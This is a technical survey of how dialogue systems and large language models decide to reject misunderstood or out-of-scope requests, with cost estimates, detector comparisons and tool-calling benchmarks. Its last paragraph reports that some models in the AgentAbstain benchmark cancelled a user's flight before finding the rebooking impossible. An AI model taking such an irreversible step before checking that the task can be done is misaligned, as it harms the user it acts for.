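In *Integrating Multiple Knowledge Sources for Utterance-Level Confidence Annotation*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2002) studied the cost of errors in 134 calls to the CMU Communicator, a telephone system for planning air travel. They report in the abstract that false acceptances and false rejections "trade-off equally" over a wide range of thresholds. Later accounts seem to conflict with this finding. Skantze, citing a 2001 conference paper on the same research, writes that false acceptances cost more than false rejections.

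Both are correct because they describe different quantities. Bohus and Rudnicky measured a call's efficiency as the number of correct items the system accepted per turn minus the number of wrong ones. They then estimated how much each type of decision lowered this efficiency.

| Decision | Cost |
|---|---|
| Accepting a misunderstood utterance that contains usable information | 2.12 |
| Rejecting a correctly understood utterance | 1.33 |
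| Rejecting a misunderstood utterance | 0.56 |
| Accepting a misunderstood utterance with nothing usable in it | 0.48 |

A harmful false acceptance costs 1.6 times as much as a false rejection. A higher threshold reduces false acceptances but causes more rejections, and their cost roughly cancels the savings. The total cost was almost flat for thresholds between 0 and 0.5. Even removing the rejection step would have made little difference to efficiency.

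An earlier version of the model gave the two errors almost identical costs, 1.46 and 1.44. It treated all accepted misunderstandings alike, including those in which the system found nothing to act on. In those cases the system tells the caller that it didn't understand, which has the same effect as a rejection.

The costs also partly reflect how the study defined efficiency. A correctly accepted item adds 1, a rejected item adds 0, and a wrongly accepted item subtracts 1. Compared with a correct acceptance, a false rejection therefore loses 1 and a false acceptance loses 2, even if neither affects the rest of the call. This scoring made a cost ratio near 2 likely from the start.

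Bohus and Rudnicky attribute the flat curve to the Communicator's design. The system made few errors, and callers could easily overwrite wrong information. For calls with low error rates alone, the best threshold was zero. Some errors were harder to correct. In one call, the system asked for the caller's name and recognized "Athens in Akron". It then asked whether he meant Athens in Georgia or Athens in Greece, and did not accept "neither" as an answer. He eventually said "Georgia", the system began planning a flight from Athens, and he asked to start over.

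### Rejection in a smart-speaker system

Alok, Gupta and Ananthakrishnan of Amazon report rejection rates for a much larger system in *Design Considerations for Hypothesis Rejection Modules in Spoken Language Understanding Systems* (2022), using requests to a smart speaker. Without rejection, the system's best interpretation was wrong for 10.9 percent of about 100,000 test requests.

One approach is to train a separate neural network to decide whether to accept an interpretation. The network receives the confidence score, the words of the request and the interpretation, so it can learn which combinations tend to be wrong. For example, it could learn to reject a music intent for a question about the time in Boston.

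| Rejection based on | Wrong interpretations accepted | Correct interpretations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (accept all) | 10.9% | 0% |
| Confidence score | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| Score, words and interpretation | 4.6% | 2.5% |

Alok and colleagues argue that asking a recovery question, or even not responding, is better than acting on a wrong interpretation. Their figures don't test this, but we can use them to calculate how much worse than a rejection a misunderstanding must be for rejection to be worthwhile. With the full network, the system rejects 8.8 percent of requests, 6.3 percent correctly and 2.5 percent wrongly. If all rejections are equally bad, rejection is worthwhile when a misunderstanding is more than 8.8 / 6.3 = 1.4 times as bad as a rejection. With the confidence score alone, the figure is 1.8. A better detector therefore makes rejection worthwhile even when misunderstandings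 do fairly little harm.

The table is for a single network that checks the system's final choice. Alok and colleagues also tried a separate network for each domain, such as music or books, to remove doubtful interpretations before the system compares domains. The error rates were almost the same, at 4.5 and 2.5 percent. Separate networks take more maintenance, but they let developers balance the two errors differently in each domain. That would suit an assistant for which a wrong song matters much less than a wrong purchase.

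### Asking before acting

A system can also check its interpretation with the user. Skantze compares four responses to "I can see a red building", said to Higgins, a system that guides pedestrians through a simulated city:

- **Accept:** go straight on to the next question.
- **Display:** repeat the information while going on, as in "Ok, a red building, can you see a tree in front of you?"
- **Clarify:** ask "A red building?" and use the information only if the user confirms it.
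- **Reject:** ask "What did you say?"

Developers often call displaying "implicit confirmation" and clarifying "explicit confirmation". Skantze measured the efficiency of each response by how many extra syllables the user and the system had to speak. The total number of syllables predicted user satisfaction better than the other efficiency measures he tried.

Suppose a user asks to go to an ATM. If the system misunderstands the destination, the mistake adds an average of 261.6 syllables, because the user may walk to the wrong place before noticing. Getting the information again after a false rejection takes about 15. At p = 0.7, Skantze's formulas give these expected costs:

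| Response | Expected cost in syllables |
|---|---|
| Accept | 78.5 |
| Display | 67.8 |
| Reject | 10.5 |
| Clarify | 8.1 |

Displaying the destination does little good because users failed to correct a wrong display 82 percent of the time. Users also failed to confirm a correct clarification 33 percent of the time, but this failure is less harmful because the system only has to ask again. Skantze suspects that users often didn't recognise what the short phrases were for, so a full question might work better.

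The best response also depends on how much the information is worth. The thresholds below follow from his formulas and estimates.

| What the user mentions | Cost of a misunderstanding | Cost of a false rejection | Reject | Clarify | Display | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A two-storey building | 11.4 | 4.6 | below 0.71 | never | never | above 0.71 |
| A mailbox | 75.9 | 55.8 | below 0.11 | 0.11–0.76 | 0.76–0.83 | above 0.83 |
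| An ATM as the destination | 261.6 | 15.0 | below 0.47 | 0.47–0.96 | never | above 0.96 |

Few places in the simulated city have a mailbox in view, so a mention of one narrows down the user's position a great deal. Getting that information wrong and throwing it away are both serious errors, so the system should ask about it even when p is quite low. Two-storey buildings are common, so a clarification question about one isn't worth asking.

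These estimates come from 16 users and a system with hand-set thresholds, and Skantze points out that new thresholds would change the data the estimates are based on. Counting syllables also leaves out any harm outside the conversation. A question from the car such as "Turn off the headlights?" would have added only a few syllables and might have prevented the crash.

### What happens after a rejection

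How much harm a rejection does depends on what the system does next. RoomLine chose at random among ten responses to a non-understanding, and Bohus and Rudnicky counted how often the system correctly understood the caller's next turn after each one.

| What the system does | Next turn understood |
|---|---|
| Moves on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Gives full help | 58.5% |
| Briefly lists what the caller can say | 56.5% |
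| Repeats its question | 49.2% |
| Explains its question and lists what the caller can say | 48.6% |
| Asks the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Repeats its question in more detail | 37.7% |
| Mentions only that it may not have understood | 35.7% |
| Asks the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stays silent | 31.2% |

The differences between the top three could be due to chance. Moving on means abandoning the question that failed. For example, if the system can't tell whether the caller wants a small or a large room, it asks whether the caller wants a particular room. Bohus and Rudnicky think this works because one error makes another more likely, and a new question ends the run of errors. This fits with Skantze's earlier experiment, in which human operators often asked a different question without admitting that they hadn't understood.

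The 64.4 percent probably overstates somewhat how well this strategy works. RoomLine could move on only where it had another way to continue, and the new question was sometimes an easy yes-or-no question. An attempt also counts as a success when the system understands the next turn, even if it never gets the information it originally asked for.

If each attempt has the same chance of success, these rates mean that recovery takes an average of 1 / 0.644 = 1.6 attempts when the system moves on and 1 / 0.337 = 3.0 when it asks the caller to repeat. Suppose a misunderstanding adds four turns to the call and each recovery attempt adds one. Then the rule p > 1 − C_rej / C_mis gives a threshold of 0.61 for a system that moves on and 0.26 for one that asks callers to repeat. A system that recovers badly from rejections should therefore reject less often. Because errors tend to come in runs, the real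 gap between the two strategies may be larger.

Asking callers to repeat themselves can work when a door slam drowned out their words, but not when the query is out of scope, because the system can't do what they want however clearly they say it. Listing the available options is more useful then, since it lets callers choose something else or give up. But the cause of the failure is usually unknown when the system has to respond. Bohus's thesis describes one way around this. A deployed system estimated each strategy's chance of success from its own calls, adjusted its choices, and learned a more effective policy in a fairly short time.

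Bohus and Rudnicky describe a common arrangement in which the system repeats its question after the first non-understanding, gives more help after the second, and transfers the caller to a person after the third in a row. If every failed recovery were another non-understanding, a system that recovered from 33.7 percent of non-understandings would transfer about 44 percent of the callers it initially failed to understand. A system that recovered from 64.4 percent would transfer about 13 percent.

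Transferring an out-of-scope request can be worth the staff time even on the first attempt, because it may be the only way for the user to get what they asked for. But a low confidence score doesn't identify these requests reliably. Among the clear requests that Schneider and colleagues' smartwatch assistant rejected, about seven were supported for every one that wasn't. If an assistant like that transferred every rejected request immediately, staff would spend most of their time on requests it could have handled itself.

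## Large language models as intent classifiers

A large language model (LLM) writes text in response to instructions, so a developer can use one to classify queries without training it on the intents. The developer lists the intents in the instructions, called a prompt, and asks which one the query belongs to. If the list includes "none of these", the model can reject a query by choosing it. In tests, LLMs catch many out-of-scope queries that ordinary classifiers accept. However, they tend to make more mistakes on supported queries, and they still accept many unsupported queries that closely resemble supported ones.

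### Intents listed in a prompt

An ordinary classifier's final layer has a set of weights for each intent, so a developer who adds an intent has to retrain it. With an LLM, the developer only edits the list of intents in the prompt. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas tested this by dividing the 150 intents of CLINC150 between two imaginary apps. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the first app's 75 intents. It classified 96.8 percent of that app's queries correctly but none of the second app's, because it had no outputs for those intents. Claude Haiku, an LLM from Anthropic, classified 94.3 percent of the first app's queries correctly and 93.9 percent of the second's when the prompt listed the relevant app's intents.

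Whether an LLM has the option to reject a query depends on the prompt and the output format. An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. Developers often restrict the output to a format that other software can read, for example by setting the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescaling the rest.

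Suppose a phone assistant has no Bluetooth intent. For the query "Turn on the Bluetooth please", the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to "none", 0.02 to *wifi_on* and 0.01 to *torch_on* (invented figures that treat each label as one token). If the output format allows only known intents, the probability of *wifi_on* rises to 0.02/0.03 = 0.67 and the phone turns on its wifi. This is the same forced choice as in an ordinary classifier, and the 0.67 does not show that the model would almost certainly have rejected the query if allowed to.

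A prompt that asks for one of the listed intents and doesn't mention rejection can have a similar effect. It is less strict, because the model can still write something else.

### Claude Haiku on CLINC150

In an August 2026 comparison, Rodrigues and Vas also tested classifiers on all 150 CLINC150 intents and the dataset's own out-of-scope queries. The LLM, claude-haiku-4-5, was given no example queries. They say its prompt listed the intent names, allowed "oos" as an answer and specified a JSON output format, but they don't print the wording. RoBERTa and a simpler model based on word frequencies learned an extra out-of-scope class from 250 examples. The test set had 4,500 in-scope and 1,000 out-of-scope queries.

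| Classifier | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 90.7 | 36.4 | 51.7 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0 | 58.1 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.0 |

Claude Haiku caught far more out-of-scope queries than RoBERTa but got almost three times as many in-scope queries wrong. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 88.5 percent for Claude Haiku and 89.1 percent for RoBERTa. We can only estimate the number of each kind of error from the recall and F1 scores, because the published figures are rounded.

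| Error | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope query assigned to a wrong intent | 169 | 328 |
| Out-of-scope query accepted | 419 | 144 |
| All misunderstandings | 588 | 472 |
| In-scope query rejected | 11 | 158 |

Claude Haiku misunderstood fewer queries than RoBERTa on this test set, in which 18 percent of queries are out of scope. If only 5 percent were out of scope and the error rates stayed the same, Claude Haiku would misunderstand about 76 queries per 1,000 and RoBERTa about 57. They would misunderstand equally many at about 11 percent. A developer therefore needs to know the share of out-of-scope queries in the system's traffic to tell from these results which classifier would misunderstand users less often.

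RoBERTa's recall also reflects how Rodrigues and Vas used it, with an extra out-of-scope class trained on only a few hundred examples. That method was also a weak detector for Larson and colleagues' BERT. Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa used the Mahalanobis distance and a threshold that accepted 95 percent of in-scope queries, and it accepted only 7.3 percent of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries. Claude Haiku accepted 14.4 percent of the out-of-scope queries and about 96.5 percent of the in-scope ones. RoBERTa's threshold comes from the test data, so a deployed system might do somewhat worse, but a fine-tuned encoder with a good detector is at least competitive here.

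On the ATIS air travel queries, which have no out-of-scope test, Claude Haiku was right 84.1 percent of the time and RoBERTa 95.9 percent. Part of the gap comes from ATIS's compound intents, such as a combined flight and airfare request, because Haiku often returned a plausible combination that wasn't on the list of intents.

The LLM was also much slower. Its median response time was 981 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 for RoBERTa, and one in twenty of its responses took longer than 1.8 seconds. The LLM cost $0.25 per 1,000 queries, while RoBERTa ran locally with no charge per query.

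### GPT-4o on near out-of-scope queries

CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries are a poor test of unsupported requests from inside a supported domain. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Sali and Toraman (2025) removed half the intents from six datasets, so that queries for those intents became unsupported, and then tested GPT-4o on the datasets. CLINC150, BANKING77 and DSTC Finance were public. The other three, called BIT3, came from real banking, insurance and telecommunications applications and had only about 5 to 10 training queries per intent.

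Sali and Toraman presented each intent to GPT-4o as a tool. Tool calling lets an LLM output the name of a function the developer has described, along with values for its parameters. They required a tool call for every query and added a tool named "fallback" for out-of-scope queries. Without that tool, GPT-4o would have had to assign every query to a known intent.

The simplest prompt gave GPT-4o only the intent names. Other versions added 10 or 45 example queries per intent, or listed only the five intents most similar to the query. One prompt also included an example of when to use the fallback. In that example, the tools included ones for cancelling a credit card and paying bills, among others, and the query "I want to learn my credit card balance" should go to the fallback. The baseline was a small classifier that rejected a query when its confidence was below 0.9.

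The first figure in each cell is the out-of-scope recall, and the second is the F1 score averaged over the known intents.

| Dataset | Small classifier with threshold | GPT-4o, names only | GPT-4o, 10 examples per intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 56.0 / 95.9 | 82.9 / 88.5 | 87.1 / 94.8 |
| DSTC Finance | 78.5 / 89.2 | 92.3 / 85.7 | 92.7 / 91.3 |
| BANKING77 | 42.5 / 92.7 | 66.0 / 77.2 | 54.9 / 90.6 |
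| BIT3 banking | 81.7 / 74.7 | 84.9 / 72.9 | 84.3 / 90.0 |
| BIT3 insurance | 85.6 / 72.3 | 80.7 / 77.7 | 70.7 / 91.1 |
| BIT3 telecoms | 86.3 / 66.3 | 81.2 / 82.6 | 78.6 / 78.0 |

Examples usually helped GPT-4o classify supported queries but sometimes made it accept more unsupported ones. On BANKING77, recall of unsupported queries fell by 11 points when Sali and Toraman added ten examples per intent, and by another point with 45. They don't explain the drop, but the examples may have made each intent look broader than its name suggested, so that similar but unsupported queries seemed to fit.

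Sali and Toraman suspect that noisy labels caused the weak results on BANKING77. GPT-4o could not work out the boundary between *card_arrival* and *card_delivery_estimate* from general knowledge about banks.

A longer list of intents also made rejection harder. When the number of known intents in CLINC150 rose from 37 to 112, recall fell from 87.4 to 78.7 percent with names only and from 91.0 to 78.1 percent with ten examples. On the insurance data, recall with examples was 87.9 percent for 17 intents and 63.7 percent for 51.

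Rodrigues and Vas recommend an LLM where handling out-of-scope queries is critical to safety, but in the other study GPT-4o accepted between a third and almost half of the unsupported queries in BANKING77. Differences in the test queries probably explain most of this apparent disagreement. On CLINC150, the only dataset both studies used to test unsupported queries, recall was 85.6 percent for Claude Haiku and 82.9 percent for GPT-4o given only intent names. The similarity may be partly luck, since the models, the unsupported queries and the number of known intents all differed. But CLINC150 covers ten domains, so a removed intent may have no similar intent left on the list, whereas all of BANKING77's intents are about banking. The recommendation therefore seems better supported for broad lists of clearly different intents than for narrow ones.

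Absolute scores like these become outdated quickly. Sali and Toraman compare their F1 score of 71.6 on BANKING77's unsupported queries with the 33.8 that Wang and colleagues reported earlier for GPT-3.5. The two studies used different prompts and splits, so not all of the improvement is due to the model. The GPT-4o version that Sali and Toraman tested is itself from August 2024.

### Combining an LLM with a small classifier

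Sali and Toraman got better results by giving GPT-4o a narrower question. A small classifier first picked a known intent. GPT-4o then received that intent's name with up to 45 example queries and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the new query belonged to that intent. GPT-4o can reject the classifier's choice but can't replace it with another intent. If the classifier picks the wrong intent for a supported query, a correct "no" turns a misunderstanding into a non-understanding, but the user still doesn't get what they asked for.

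The experiments used a neutral prompt and a sceptical one with an instruction to watch for subtle differences. The cells again show out-of-scope recall and F1 on the known intents.

| Dataset | Neutral prompt | Sceptical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 96.8 / 95.8 | 99.4 / 90.5 |
| DSTC Finance | 95.9 / 92.1 | 98.4 / 88.4 |
| BANKING77 | 62.7 / 93.0 | 84.0 / 89.7 |
| BIT3 banking | 84.6 / 87.3 | 94.0 / 81.4 |
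| BIT3 insurance | 79.8 / 86.4 | 85.6 / 82.3 |
| BIT3 telecoms | 83.4 / 83.1 | 93.0 / 75.6 |

The wording of the prompt has much the same effect as a rejection threshold. On BANKING77, the sceptical prompt caught 21 points more of the unsupported queries and lost only 3 points on the known intents. On CLINC150, it gained 2.6 points on unsupported queries and lost 5.3 on known intents. But a developer can't set a prompt to a chosen error rate as they can a threshold, so they have to test each wording.

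A third prompt also showed examples from the small classifier's second and third choices, labelled as not belonging to the intent. It raised recall on the insurance data to 90.2 percent with almost no loss on the known intents.

The narrower question helped weaker models most. On CLINC150 with names only, recall was 54.8 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 55.5 percent for Llama 3.1-70b, far below GPT-4o's. With the neutral yes-or-no prompt, all three models had recall between 95 and 97 percent.

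This system still sends every query to an LLM, including those on which the small classifier is almost certainly right. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025), the researchers describe a system that sends only the uncertain ones:

1. DistilBERT, a small encoder, picks a known intent.
2. A second method tries to reconstruct the query's encoding from patterns it learned from the training queries. A large reconstruction error means that the query is unusual.
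3. If the error is below a threshold, the system keeps DistilBERT's choice.
4. Otherwise, Llama 3.1-8B receives descriptions of DistilBERT's three most likely intents and chooses one of them or "out of scope".

They fine-tuned Llama without any out-of-scope queries. For each training query, they made one example that paired it with DistilBERT's three most likely intents and another that paired it with three random wrong intents, for which the correct answer was "out of scope". The random intents probably make these examples easier than real cases, in which the three candidates are the intents closest to the query. On 6,492 real messages to the company's own booking system, with every message sent to Llama, fine-tuning raised out-of-scope recall from 40.3 to 69.8 percent and in-scope accuracy from 76.8 to 85.6 percent. Precision stayed at about 51 percent, so about half of the rejected messages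 were in scope.

The public tests used HINT3, a set of messages sent to live chatbots. Zaera and colleagues compare their system with an earlier method by Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), which uses two passes through an LLM. The cells show in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall.

| Chatbot | Uncertain queries to Llama 3.1-8B | Two-pass method |
|---|---|---|
| Mattresses | 75.9 / 84.0 | 76.7 / 71.5 |
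| Supplements | 83.0 / 74.4 | 73.6 / 78.2 |
| Gaming | 55.7 / 74.8 | 41.1 / 95.0 |

For the gaming chatbot, the two-pass method had the higher F1 score, even though it gave the right intent for only 41 percent of supported messages. Most of that chatbot's test messages were out of scope, so a system that rejects many messages gets a higher score.

The threshold for sending queries to Llama limits how many out-of-scope queries the system can catch, because the system accepts DistilBERT's choice of intent for every query it doesn't send. On the supplements data, the strictest setting sent only 70 percent of out-of-scope queries to Llama, so recall could not exceed 70 percent. The most generous setting sent 96 percent. Average F1 over the three chatbots was 0.722 at the strictest setting, 0.761 at the most generous, and 0.757 when every query went to Llama, so sending the remaining queries brought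 no benefit.

Zaera and colleagues give no prices or response times. At the price Rodrigues and Vas report for Claude Haiku, a system that sent 30 percent of its queries to an LLM would cost 7.5 cents per 1,000 queries instead of 25, though users would still wait about a second for a response to those queries. A model the company runs itself would have different costs. The savings shrink when much of the traffic is unsupported. In the gaming data, where Zaera and colleagues counted about 68 percent of messages as out of scope, even the strictest setting sent more than half of all messages to Llama.

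### Detectors that read internal states

An LLM represents each token as a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, at every layer. A detector can use these hidden states to reject a query before the LLM writes an answer, but only if the developer can get them. Most companies that sell LLM access over the internet don't provide them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, propose a detector with a guaranteed limit on false rejections. They leave the LLM unchanged and fit a linear classifier at each layer to separate the hidden states of supported and unsupported queries. They then choose the layer that separates them best and set the rejection threshold using supported queries that were not used in the fitting.

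The guarantee comes from a counting argument. Suppose M is 99 and the developer wants to reject at most 5 percent of supported queries. The developer ranks the 99 scores, where a high score means a query looks unsupported, and uses the 95th lowest as the threshold. If a new supported query comes from the same source as those 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks (ties aside). It therefore has a 5 percent chance of ranking in the top 5 and exceeding the threshold. Li and colleagues state a slightly looser limit of ε + 1/(M + 1), where ε is the target rate, which gives 6 percent in this example.

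This technique, called conformal calibration, limits false rejections but not false acceptances. A detector that scored queries at random would meet this limit while accepting about 95 percent of unsupported queries. The limit applies to the average over all supported queries, so the rate of false rejections could be much higher for a rare intent.

The guarantee requires new supported queries to be exchangeable with the calibration queries, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. A change in wording can break this condition. Li and colleagues had an LLM paraphrase 500 banking queries without changing the intents. With a target of 5 percent, the linear classifier rejected 13 percent of the paraphrases, and the Mahalanobis distance at the same layer rejected all of them. The bound doesn't cover this case, which arises when users say "erase reservation" instead of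 "cancel reservation".

The system's second part monitors a stream of queries for signs that too many are unsupported. It keeps a running total E that starts at 1, and each decision multiplies E as follows:

- a rejection multiplies it by p₁/ε̄
- an acceptance multiplies it by (1 − p₁)/(1 − ε̄)

Here ε̄ is the limit on false rejections and p₁ is a higher rejection rate that the developer fixes in advance. With ε̄ = 0.05 and p₁ = 0.30, these factors are 6 and about 0.74. If the system rejects 5 percent of queries, the average factor is 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × 0.74, which is 1, so E isn't expected to grow. By a standard theorem, the chance that E ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 percent, however long the developer watches. Three rejections in a row raise E from 1 to 216.

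A high E is evidence about the stream as a whole but doesn't show which queries are unsupported. With these factors, E grows in the long run only if the system rejects more than about 15 percent of queries, so occasional unsupported queries in otherwise ordinary traffic would probably go unnoticed.

The detector's performance depends on how similar the supported and unsupported queries are. When the supported queries were about travel and the unsupported ones about banking, the linear classifier caught 94 percent of the unsupported ones at the 5 percent target. On BANKING77, split into 38 supported and 39 unsupported intents, the AUROC was 95.8 in one experiment but 45, below chance, in another, where the system caught only 4 percent of unsupported queries. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. It may depend on how closely the unsupported queries used to fit the classifier resembled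 those in the test. Plain confidence scored 46.8, but comparing it with the better result is unfair because the classifier was fitted on unsupported examples and confidence needs none.

Reading the hidden states takes very little extra time if the LLM will process the query anyway. The detector increased processing time from 9.6 to 9.8 milliseconds.

Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, describe a detector that needs only examples of supported queries. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often label these features, for example as "terms related to business acquisitions". The detector keeps the ten strongest features at each layer, ignoring those active on too much text, and learns which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next.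 It rejects queries whose feature sequences are too improbable.

They compared it with a method that takes more compute, which fine-tunes a copy of the LLM on supported text and measures how much this raises the query's probability. These are the AUROC scores with Gemma 2, a family of open LLMs from Google, at 2 and 9 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Feature sequences, 2B | Feature sequences, 9B | Fine-tuned copy, 2B | Fine-tuned copy, 9B |
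|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIPS | 97.0 | 90.0 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| ROSTD | 95.3 | 94.5 | 97.3 | 95.5 |
| CLINC150 | 73.9 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 84.9 |

To catch 95 percent of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, the smaller model's detector would have to reject 83 percent of the supported queries. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to the number and variety of intents. With 150 intents covering unrelated tasks, almost any query produces features that some supported intent also produces.

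They describe all three tests as near out-of-distribution, but the SNIPS result is weak evidence of how the detector handles requests that resemble supported ones. The supported intents concern music, books and films, while the unsupported requests are for weather forecasts and restaurant bookings. A test on news articles, with the topic as the label, better shows how the detector handles near inputs. With business news as the supported topic, it accepted an article about Intel's higher profits, which the dataset labels as science and technology, though a human editor might well have accepted it too.

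### Calling a tool when none fits

An LLM that can call tools makes the same decision as an intent classifier. Each tool corresponds to an intent, its parameters correspond to the details of a request, and a query that no tool can serve is out of scope. The model can usually reply in text instead, so it has to choose a tool only if the developer requires a call.

The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard benchmark for tool use, includes queries for which every available tool is irrelevant. A model passes if it explains that no tool is relevant or replies without calling one. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models passed 80.2 percent of these tests on average. Open-source models failed as many as 37.5 percent.

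A model is much more likely to call an irrelevant tool if the query contains a value for each of the tool's parameters. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only tool checks prices for Nintendo Switch games, but it takes a game title and a region, and the query supplies both. Liu, Lin and colleagues built 5,050 such cases and tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

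| Tool offered | Wrong calls |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0 to 0.2% |
| Wrong service, but the query fills every parameter | 10.5 to 41.9% |

Adding parameters that the query also filled made wrong calls more frequent, reaching 90.4 percent for one model. Changing one parameter to something the query didn't mention, such as whether to include downloadable extras, reduced wrong calls by 58 percent in Qwen3-8B and 83 percent in Watt-Tool-8B. The tool was useless to the user before and after the change, so the models were responding partly to how well the query fitted its parameters. The Bluetooth request can mislead an ordinary classifier in a similar way.

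Liu, Lin and colleagues also found that the models used separate sets of internal connections to check the tool's purpose and to match its parameters. Adjusting the balance between them reduced wrong calls by 80 percent without harming general tool use. All these figures are for fairly small models, and the main Qwen3 tests had step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Their near-zero error rates with random tools are hard to reconcile with the leaderboard's 20 percent. The leaderboard's irrelevant tools may be more closely related to the queries than randomly chosen ones, or differences in the models and scoring may explain the gap.

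Neither test penalises needless refusals, because calling a tool is always wrong in both, so a model that never called one would get a perfect score. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing tasks in pairs. One version of each task is feasible, and the other differs in a single detail that should make the model refuse or ask for clarification. A lack of suitable tools is one of eight reasons for doing so, and others include missing information and conflicting instructions. A model gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly, so always acting and always refusing both score zero, and deciding at random scores at most 25 percent on average.

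Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran 17 models on 263 pairs. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right, and 13 of the models got fewer than half. These scores cover all eight reasons, so they don't measure how often a model calls an unsuitable tool. The researchers also found that how well a model refuses is largely independent of how well it completes tasks. If so, developers can't rely on more capable models to solve the problem.

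Some models refused only after they had acted. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, they cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat, and then told the user the rebooking had failed. A check of the final message alone might count this as a refusal, so the benchmark also checks the record of tool calls. An ordinary intent classifier can't fail in quite this way, because it decides whether to reject a request before the system does anything.
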